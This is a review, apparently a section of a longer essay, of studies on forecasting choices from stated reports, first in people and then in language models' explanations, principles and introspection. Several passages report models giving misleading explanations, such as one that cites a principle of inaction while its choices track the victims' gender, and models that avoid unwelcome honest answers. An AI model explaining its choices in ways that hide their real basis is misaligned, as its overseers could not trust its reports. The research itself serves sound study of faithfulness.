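The method is less precise than the 7.66 figure suggests. Other reasonable ways of selecting and combining the reports gave forecasts from 6.4 to 9.6 points in the same direction. An automatic procedure that chose among all the hypothetical questions could have picked the two-question model, but it picked models that overstated the price effect by 28% in one direction and 55% in the other. The two-question model also exaggerated how much the price response differs between snacks. When it predicted a 10-point difference between two snacks, the real difference averaged about 6.5 points.

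In the last two rows of the table, extrapolation uses much better evidence. The forecaster knows how real purchases of 80% of the snacks responded to the price change and predicts the response of the rest. With that evidence, past choices predicted about as well as calibrated reports. So the reports' large advantage came from the lack of relevant variation in the choices.

Adding reports to the better choice data still reduced the mean squared error by about 20% in one direction and 12% in the other. This incremental validity is larger than in most of the shopping and hunting studies.

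Some of the questions are versions of the remedies economists recommend for hypothetical bias, and the results suggest that reducing bias doesn't necessarily make answers more informative. In an appendix, Bernheim and colleagues report that the script reduced the average overstatement of purchases from 6.9 points to 2.5. But the answers people gave after reading it implied a price effect about two and a half times the real one, a larger error than with the standard question. Answers to the standard question also correlated more strongly with real purchases than answers to any other hypothetical question.

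### Why biased reports can still be useful

Bernheim and colleagues assume that a choice x depends on how the options seem to the chooser, for example how tasty, filling or embarrassing they are. If a stands for these subjective attributes, then

x = C(a),

where C is the process that turns them into a choice. A forecaster can't observe a, only the reports n. But if each set of reports corresponds to one set of attributes, so that a = f(n), then

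x = C(f(n)).

The forecaster can estimate the whole relation between n and x without knowing C or f. Suppose people whose liking for a snack is really 3 out of 7 always report 5, and those whose liking is really 5 always report 6. Every report is wrong, but a forecaster who has seen what people buy after reporting 5 or 6 can still predict purchases correctly.

The method fails if the same report means different things in different cases. People might exaggerate their liking for fruit, because it sounds virtuous, but not their liking for candy. A 6 for an apple would then indicate less liking than a 6 for a chocolate bar. The proposed remedy is to ask about the source of the distortion too. If z is the pressure to sound virtuous, people's reports about a and z together may be enough to recover both, even if each report is distorted. This is one reason the experiment asked what others would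 think and whether people understate their inclination to choose a snack.

### Portability

The same argument is supposed to explain why reports could help predict choices in unfamiliar cases. Bernheim and colleagues call a piece of information portable if it has the same implications for choice in different contexts. Sugar content isn't very portable, because people may want more sugar in chocolate but not in mustard. A forecaster who learned from potato chips that people like salt and crunchiness would predict demand for ice cream badly, but ratings of tastiness should carry over. Tastiness ratings would not carry over to paperback novels, but information about whether a person's friends would approve of a purchase might.

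Answers to hypothetical choices should be even more portable, since "I would buy it" means the same for a novel as for a snack. But the bias in such answers varies with the context. Bernheim and colleagues cite List and Shogren's earlier finding that corrections for individuals' hypothetical bias do not transfer reliably from one setting to another. They hope that other reports, such as those about social approval, can account for the variation.

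The experiment only modestly supports portability. Adding less portable information to the reports, such as calories, sugar, food category and other physical features, hardly changed the accuracy of the forecasts. But the experiment only tested whether the relation between reports and purchases held from one price to another for the same 189 snacks. A proper test of portability would estimate the relation on snacks and use it to forecast purchases of something quite different.

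### How far the result reaches

Price is about the easiest condition to change. Everyone understands it, and a lower price makes a snack more attractive much as a better flavour does. A new case that introduces a different consideration, such as a predictor that has modelled the chooser, might change both the reports and how they relate to choices.

The forecasts were also for groups. The researchers compared the share of one group that said yes with the share of another group that bought, so individual quirks could average out. They did not show that a person's reports would forecast that person's own purchases. To show that, they would have needed reports and real choices from the same person on many decisions, and the reports might have influenced the choices, or the reverse.

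A forecaster can't confirm in advance that the relation will hold in the new case, and can only test whether it holds across the cases already observed. Bernheim and colleagues did this by splitting the snacks into a more popular and a less popular half and looking for models that predicted one half well from the other. Compared with their first model using all the reports, the models favoured by this search were generally more accurate in predicting purchases at $0.75 but often less accurate for those at $0.25.

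They also warn that such tests can lead a forecaster to discard the most important report. If the new case differs from the old ones mainly in how embarrassing the options are, but embarrassment hardly varied in the old cases, a model chosen for its accuracy on those cases may leave out embarrassment. The forecaster then needs some understanding of how the new case differs and may have to insist on keeping the question about embarrassment.

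The participants evaluated particular snacks at particular prices, including the new price. Nobody asked them for a general rule about when they buy snacks. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for asking about the new case than for deducing an answer from a stated rule.

### Later tests

*Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) states the method's conditions more exactly. Options that receive the same reports must lead to the same average choice in the new case as in the old one. Reports about the new case must also fall within the range of reports about the old one, or the forecaster has to guess how reports relate to choices outside that range. The forecaster can check this second condition, called overlap, before seeing any choices in the new case.

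Without overlap, estimates can be far off, as they were in the snack data. Using stated willingness to pay and purchases at $0.75, the researchers estimated a price effect of 7.8 points, close to the real 7.5. Using the same question and purchases at $0.25, they estimated 14.7 points. At the lower price, most people had stated a value high enough to buy almost any of the snacks, so the data contained little information about snacks that only a minority would pay for. The relation between stated and real purchases had a different shape for those snacks.

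The 2021 paper argues that a new policy ordinarily creates a new mixture of familiar motives rather than new motives. But it acknowledges that answers to hypothetical questions may be less useful when people find the new situation hard to imagine, which is most likely in the most novel cases.

The researchers also tried the method outside the laboratory, on a website where people lend small sums to borrowers and sponsors sometimes match the loans. They wanted to know how much matching speeds up fundraising. Matched loans raise money much faster, but partly because sponsors favour borrowers who would have attracted lenders anyway. The researchers took 300 borrowers' profiles, edited some to add or remove the notice of a match, and recruited 833 people online to evaluate the profiles. They then used the real fundraising record to calibrate these evaluations.

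To measure the true effect, the researchers arranged for matching funds to go to an essentially arbitrary tenth of new loans. Matching raised the speed of fundraising by 1.24 on a roughly logarithmic scale. A simple comparison of matched and unmatched loans gave 2.55, and adjusting for the borrower's gender, region and line of business made the estimate worse. Estimates from calibrated evaluations ranged from 0.90 to 1.63, depending on the statistical model. None of these differs significantly from 1.24, but the range is wide. If the scale is treated as logarithmic, they imply that matching makes fundraising 2.5 to 5 times as fast, compared with a true figure of about 3.5.

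Matching was already in use on the site, so this test is stronger evidence that reports can correct a misleading record than that they can forecast something unprecedented. In a revised version of the paper, Bernheim and colleagues also allow hypothetical bias to differ between the old and new conditions, which relaxes the assumption most likely to fail in an unfamiliar case.

Naecker (2015), in *The Lives of Others*, applied the method to organ donation. American states word the donor question on their driver's licence forms in too many ways for an ordinary statistical model to handle with so few states. Naecker used people's reactions to the forms to estimate that requiring a yes or no answer lowers registration by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with letting people opt in by ticking a box.

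In an earlier experiment by Johnson and Goldstein that used hypothetical choices, 42% of people said they would register as organ donors when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to answer yes or no. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) tested the two wordings on real registrations through an experiment linked to the Massachusetts donor registry. Among 377 people who were not yet donors, registration was 2 to 4 percentage points lower with the yes-or-no question, but the difference was not statistically significant. Records from states that had changed their wording showed no overall effect.

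Naecker's estimate was therefore far closer to real behaviour than the 37-point gain in hypothetical choices. However, Kessler and Roth did not set out to test Naecker's forecast, and their results can't distinguish a fall of 2 or 3 points from no effect. Uncalibrated answers may not always be so misleading. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared five real field studies with hypothetical versions of them, and found that the hypothetical answers tended to get the direction of an effect right but not its size.

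In 2014, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel showed that nonverbal responses, in this case brain activity recorded while people were not making choices, could also help predict what people would choose. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that such measurements might avoid some of the ways context distorts what people say. If so, the same relation between responses and choices might hold across very different kinds of decision, but this is still an open question.

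## Do models' explanations and stated principles help predict their later answers?

People's reports about snacks helped predict what they would buy, once researchers had calibrated the reports against real purchases. A forecaster might also use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its next, since most models will explain any answer they give. For example, a model might say it took one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor had modelled its reasoning. The main tests of whether such explanations help used medical, financial and moral questions instead of Newcomb-like problems.

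### Predicting a second answer from the first

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical case, a model read a short profile, answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then forecast what the first model would answer about a slightly different profile. The predictor made one forecast from the first profile and answer alone, and another with the explanation as well.

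The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain profiles of people, with questions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, leaving a job and signing up for a bank deposit. The two profiles in each pair differed in at most two features, such as age or occupation. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers used five models as predictors and averaged their accuracy.

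Simulatability gain is the rise in an observer's accuracy at predicting a model once the observer has read the model's explanation. A forecaster who is already 95% accurate can't gain more than five points, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a forecaster's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.87, the gain is 7 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.07/0.20 = 0.35. This means the forecaster makes 35% fewer errors with the explanations than without them. A normalised gain of 1 would mean perfect forecasts, and a negative one would mean the explanations made the forecasts less accurate.

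Explanations improved the forecasts for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain from 11% to 37%. The first two rows below show the extremes.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 36.5% |
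| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 points | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 points | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 points | 28.4% |

Among the Qwen 3 models, the larger ones gave more useful explanations. The proprietary models showed no such trend, and letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user improved forecasts more than their reasoning traces did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722.

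### Where the gain came from

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the five predictors wrongly forecast a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with it. A forecaster with a longer record of the model's answers could have learned how often its answers change, and might have made some of the same correction without the explanations.

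Better predictors also gained less from explanations. The three weaker ones started at 65% to 68% accuracy and gained 11 or 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started at 78% and 79% and gained about 5. Having less room to improve explains only part of the difference, because explanations removed about 34% of the errors of the weakest predictor, Qwen 3 32B, but only 23% of the errors of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash.

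Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and excluded predictors related to the models involved.

| Family being predicted | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Difference |
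|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Models' own explanations were more useful than the substitutes in every family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model, but the substitutes delivered 88% to 95% of the gain. For a predictor that starts at 72% accuracy, the differences in the last column amount to only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. A forecaster can therefore get most of the benefit without asking the model anything, by having another model write a plausible account of its answer. Self-knowledge may or may not explain the remainder.

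Occasionally the model's own explanation makes a large difference in predicting its later answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave most weight to her short tenure of at most two years, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and entry-level job, given her age and education. In the second profile, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors forecast each model's second answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation and wrongly when they read the other model's.

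The two models had given the same answer for different reasons, much as EDT and FDT agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem. A forecaster could not have predicted from their first answers alone which model would change its mind.

### Explanations that mislead

All five predictors forecast the second answer wrongly for roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which may be too harsh in some cases because the predictors might have been wrong without them too. Some models also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and an explanation of a single answer can't remove that randomness. But randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction. A forecaster who always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, while the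 real predictors reached 36%.

GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in a dilemma about a self-driving car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers at risk it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the victims' genders, going straight on would still have followed that principle, but GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here.

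Both of GPT-5.2's choices fit a policy of sparing the women. The first choice, taken by itself, fits that policy and the principle of inaction equally well, and the model's explanation pointed the predictors to the wrong one. A longer record of choices, with the men in the car's path in some cases and the women in others, could have distinguished the two without any explanation.

Moral dilemmas were the worst dataset, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. Explanations by all the Gemma 3 models made forecasts of their moral choices worse, and for Gemma 3 12B the normalised gain was −30%. This is discouraging for predicting choices in Newcomb-like problems, which resemble moral dilemmas more than medical records and in which a model can cite a respectable principle for either choice. On the other hand, a model trained to avoid bias has an obvious reason not to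 mention gender, whereas choosing one box or two is a less sensitive matter. But in the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two profiles differed in race or sex than when they differed in other ways, and they misled more often when the profiles differed in education or occupation.

A model's stated confidence may help a forecaster tell in advance which of its explanations to trust. Each model rated its confidence in its answer as high, medium or low, though these ratings did not indicate whether the answers were correct. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved forecasts by 16.8 points when its confidence was high and by 8.9 points when it was medium. The other proprietary models showed the same pattern, but smaller open models did not do so consistently. A forecaster who also has a record of a model's choices could use its stated confidence to decide when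 to rely on its explanations.

### How much carries over to a novel dilemma

These results come from pairs of similar cases. The profiles in a pair differed in one or two of their 8 to 13 features, and even the paired moral dilemmas involved the same kinds of characters in different numbers. By contrast, the termite letter shares little with Newcomb's problem beyond a very accurate predictor and a sum of $1,000. When Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three and then to five, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell each time.

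The predictors also saw only one earlier answer, while a forecaster with a battery of dilemmas might have seen a hundred. After enough profiles, the forecaster would be able to tell from the answers alone that GPT-5.2 gives great weight to how long someone has been in a job. The gains therefore measure what explanations add to a single answer, and explanations probably add less to a long record.

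The choice of test cases also affects the result in other ways. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked three models yes-or-no questions that depend on background facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and had them explain their answers. They then built follow-up questions by several methods. Some came from a language model, and others made a specific change, such as replacing a word ("Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"), adjusting a quantity ("all birds" became "some birds"), overturning an assumption or adding a relevant fact.

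Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The weaker judge usually gained most when the follow-up replaced a word, while the stronger judge's gains were among its largest when the follow-up changed a quantity. When the follow-up added facts, the stronger judge was already 63% accurate without the explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one, so there was less room for the explanation to improve its accuracy. Follow-ups written by language models sometimes produced large gains, but these varied more across models and types of explanation.

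An accuracy of 41% on yes-or-no questions looks worse than guessing, probably because judges could decide that the first answer did not settle the second. If so, some of the gain may come from judges being more willing to guess after reading an explanation. The gains differ too much in kind from those of Mayne and colleagues to compare the numbers directly. In both studies, explanations helped on average and helped strong predictors less. Hong and Roth also ran a test with people, using 50 of the original questions with seven follow-ups each, and explanations improved people's forecasts too.

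In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that tests of this general type can show whether an explanation reflects a model's real reasoning. Models can give different answers to the same prompt. A missing comma can also change an answer, so the change may have nothing to do with the feature the researcher meant to change. Artificial test cases may contain patterns that a model can exploit, and asking for an explanation can alter the answer being explained.

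Most of these objections matter less to someone who only wants an accurate forecast. An explanation that leads to correct predictions is useful whether or not it describes what happened inside the model, and Herrewijnen and colleagues deliberately leave predictive usefulness out of their discussion. Mayne and colleagues drew their profiles from existing datasets, which avoids most of the problem with artificial cases. They also got similar gains from Qwen 3 32B with three wordings of the prompt. Still, sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for forecasts about dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues found that some models stopped cooperating when a prompt gave the percentage difference between two agents instead of their similarity. If a model had explained its cooperation by citing similarity, that explanation would not have helped a forecaster predict the change.

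### General principles and choices in context

A stated decision rule is much more general than an explanation of why one employee will leave. Most studies of models' general principles and values report a gap between what models endorse and what they choose.

*Alignment Revisited* used 23 questions about principles, each in ten paraphrases, and compared a model's answers with its choices in particular situations. The questions covered moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other subjects. The researchers put the questions and the situations to the models in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it. They measured the gap as

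D = |share of situations in which the choice fits the principle − share of paraphrases in which the model endorses it|.

If a model endorses a principle in all ten paraphrases but follows it in only 63% of situations, D is 0.37. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from 0.20 on fairness to 0.62 on reciprocity. On one question about risk, it was 1, a complete reversal. The comparison excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, though it made choices in particular situations.

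In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save five. The researchers count the second choice as a departure from a utilitarian principle. A forecaster who had inferred "minimise deaths" from the model's first answer would have predicted that choice wrongly, partly by reading a narrow statement as a general rule. The model had agreed only to sacrificing one life for five, and its answer did not cover sacrificing two.

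Other questions are about something different from the choices they are supposed to predict. GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness before money when choosing partners. It preferred a very attractive woman to a better-paid one when told that it was Peter, but preferred the better-paid man when told that it was Kate. Its first answer was about people in general, so one woman's choice doesn't contradict it. The average gap therefore probably overstates how often the models broke principles they had endorsed.

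In the example about Kate, GPT-4.1 explained its answer by saying that she would want a compatible partner with long-term stability. It did not mention her gender, even though that was the only difference between the two situations. As with the self-driving car, a forecaster would have learned more by changing only her gender than by reading the explanation.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that *Alignment Revisited* used hypothetical situations and so compared one kind of statement with another. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they chose. Most models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These choices determined what the model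 did next, but the study did not test whether models' statements could have predicted them.

### Letting a model say that it depends

Some of the measured gap between models' stated values and their choices comes from forcing models to state a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and used the answers to rank 16 values. They produced a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

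| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| must pick one value | must pick one action | varies widely between models |
| may answer "equal" or "depends" | must pick one action | clearly higher for many models |
| may answer "equal" or "depends" | may answer "equal" or "depends" | near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers about values raised the correlation between its stated values and its choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7. If a model has no real preference between creativity and privacy, forcing it to pick one produces an arbitrary answer that adds noise to the ranking. When the model may abstain, the preferences it does state are more likely to match its choices. Across 16 models, capability and agreement had a correlation of 0.58 when neutral answers were allowed, but there was no such relationship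 with forced answers.

A forecaster who asks for a model's decision theory should therefore allow "none" and "it depends on the case" as answers. The question "CDT or EDT?" forces a choice, which may partly explain why Kimi K2.6 chose CDT in 12% of samples. Allowing neutral answers yields better statements but fewer of them. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the comparisons, and in those cases the forecaster has no statement to use.

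When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, which left too few choices to rank their values reliably. This matters for forecasting what AI agents will do, because they often have more than two options. For example, a model that said it would refuse a blackmailer might, in a real task, ask its user what to do.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. The researchers cite earlier work in which reminding models of a list of values improved agreement by about 23% when the list had three values, but by only about 4% when it had six. A ranking of 16 values can place truthfulness above privacy, for example, without indicating how much privacy must be at stake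 to justify a small lie.

### From preferences to advice and effort

Models' statements about particular things predict some of their behaviour very well. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, measured five models' preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model compared all 2,556 possible pairs five times. It also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and this ranking correlated with the pairwise results at 0.91 to 0.92. The study then tested whether these preferences predicted the models' behaviour in separate conversations with a simulated user.

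| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising which of two entities to donate to | correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities | correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise on a donation | more refusals for less preferred entities, correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation for an entity | slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
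| Completing agentic tasks to win a donation for an entity | no significant effect in any model |

The advice question was very similar to the original one. A model that prefers one charity to another when asked directly will probably recommend it to a user, especially since the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The correlations show that a model's preferences carry over between conversations and into its advice, which is useful to know, but giving this advice is very different from facing a novel dilemma.

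Any effects on performance were tiny. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy on the reading questions rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entity to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On the agentic tasks, which included web research and computer security challenges, the researchers compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities, with five attempts at each of 69 tasks per entity. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect there. They suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best whoever benefits.

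Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when success would fund an outcome they ranked highly. When success would fund something plainly harmful, however, judges preferred the models' work to work written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. The models' individual rankings did not help predict effort, but a general expectation that models resist causing harm would have helped a little. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it, so the finding that rankings don't affect effort may not hold for every task.

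Refusing to pay a blackmailer is a choice between options, so the donation advice is a closer comparison than a model's effort on an essay. The null results are more relevant if the dilemma is buried in a long task, because an AI agent that prefers to cooperate with copies of itself may not look any harder for signs that it is dealing with one.

### How specific a statement has to be

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared broad and specific statements. The researchers gave 11 models a standard personality questionnaire, with items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", and a second questionnaire about the exact behaviour to be tested, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The models then played the card game or did one of three other tasks, which measured whether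 they went along with a group's wrong answers, reported their confidence honestly, or associated words in stereotyped ways. The researchers varied the settings and prompts to get about 54 observations for each model and questionnaire measure, and calculated how closely a model's behaviour followed its answers.

| Task, in the same conversation as the questionnaire | Correlation with specific statements | Best correlation with personality traits |
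|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting of confidence | 0.67 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Going along with a group | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

Across these three tasks, the specific statements had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, similar to the correlation psychologists find between people's intentions and their behaviour. The statements therefore account for about 16% of the variation in behaviour (0.40 squared), while the personality traits account for almost none.

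The models could still see their questionnaire answers when they did these tasks, and asking them to evaluate a way of behaving tended to make them adopt it. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the statements no longer predicted whether a model would go along with a group, but neither did its behaviour in other conversations. For honesty and stereotyped associations, where behaviour was more stable, statements still had some predictive value. Asking a model to adopt a persona made its statements steadier but did not make its behaviour match them.

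A statement can also predict the opposite of what it describes. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias went on to make more stereotyped associations, with a correlation of −0.59. A forecaster who believed these reports would have done worse than chance, but one who had seen earlier results could have reversed the prediction and done quite well. However, a correction learned from one model could ruin forecasts for another, because the correlation between statements and behaviour across the tasks was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

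This kind of correction also works only if the errors are regular. Abels and colleagues used menu choices to predict models' behaviour in games. Their forecasts of a model's own earnings were consistently too low, which a forecaster could correct for. But the size and direction of the errors in forecasting the partner's earnings and the state of the environment varied with the game and the model.

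Together, the studies suggest that a model's statement helps predict its choice in a new case if it identifies something in that case and indicates which choice that favors. "She has been there for less than two years" does this for the employee, as does "I intend to flip cards carefully" for the card game. "I am cautious" and a ranking of 16 values are too general to do so. The traffic dilemma shows that even a specific reason can be the wrong one.

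"I follow FDT" fits neither group neatly. It covers as many situations as a personality trait, but unlike a trait or a value, it gives a definite answer once someone has worked out which facts depend on the agent's decision. The poor record of broad values is therefore only indirect evidence that "I follow FDT" would predict answers poorly. The model works out those facts in its own analysis of the dilemma, which Mythos 5's transcripts included.

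A forecaster can also ask a model what would change its answer. The reply can be more specific than a theory but more general than an intention. For example, a model might say that it takes one box only while the predictor's accuracy is above (M + T)/(2M). Gemini did something similar for cooperation when it wrote down the similarity at which it would switch. The one-box rule covers every prize and level of accuracy, including the $1,001 version, but it does not cover the termite letter, which has no box to take.

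## Do models' reports reflect what drives their choices?

A model might say that it takes one box only when the predictor's accuracy is above (M + T)/(2M). It might say this because it compares expected payoffs when it chooses, or because the formula appears in many discussions of Newcomb's problem. In either case, the statement could fit every choice on record. A model that compares expected payoffs will probably do so again in the termite letter dilemma, but one that has only picked up the formula might choose either way.

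A model's report of how it decides should stay accurate in new dilemmas if it comes from the process behind the model's choices. If the report is copied from what people write about decision theory, it will be accurate only where the model happens to behave as that writing describes.

People's reports have a similar weakness. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their own judgments. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises their view, people explain their judgments using general theories, so their explanations are right when the theories are correct and fail when the real influence isn't obvious. An onlooker with the same theories could explain the judgments just as well. Later research found that people will even explain choices they did not make.

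### Instilling a policy and asking the model to describe it

Researchers can rule out copying by giving a model a policy that nobody has written about. Jan Betley and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2025. They fine-tuned models, or trained them further on chosen examples, until the models tended to take risks or to avoid them. The examples showed this behaviour without describing it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to take risks could still answer "risk-seeking" when asked how it chooses between lotteries.

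Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training the models to take risks may, as a side effect, have taught them to call themselves risk-seeking. Such self-descriptions may also be narrow. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a model's weights is enough to produce them, and that the internal representations behind them are specific to one domain.

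Plunkett and colleagues asked models for much more detail. They invented 100 agents who each make one type of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height. The agent prefers the option with the higher score,

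score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is a feature on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and worked out which weights best fitted those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

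| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the model's choices, with the instilled weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights, with the fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported by the original model, with the fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights, with the fitted weights, after training on correct reports about other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could not have guessed the weights from what people usually want, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights (third row), which confirms this. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

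Training on correct reports also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that nobody had instilled. When the models chose on behalf of 100 new agents, the correlation between the weights they reported and the weights fitted to their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. People's reports may not be much more accurate. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite from studies of people is about 0.80, and some studies found lower accuracy.

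These results don't show that reports add anything to a record of choices. The researchers judged the reports against weights fitted to the choices, so a forecaster who had those choices could fit the same weights and ignore the reports. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the model has better access to these weights than an outsider only if the outsider can't sample its choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also studied choices between options with several features. The models' other choices helped substantially to predict new ones, but their reports of which feature had decided a choice were only partly right.

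### Accurate reports can come long after the choices

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models of different sizes. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, and grounded if it also comes from the process that produces those choices. Using a report to predict choices in new cases depends on grounding, because a report can match past choices by luck or through a separate process.

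A model can evidently follow a consistent policy without being able to describe it. All five models learned to choose as the instilled preferences required, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report those preferences. With better training settings, its reports became accurate, though much later than its choices. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the instilled preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The final reports of two of the smaller models correlated negatively with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

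The researchers then looked for the difference inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in the accurate version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate one. They hypothesize that the parts of the model that produce words can use this information only if it is available early enough. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its preferences and repeated its training, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

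They also built 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

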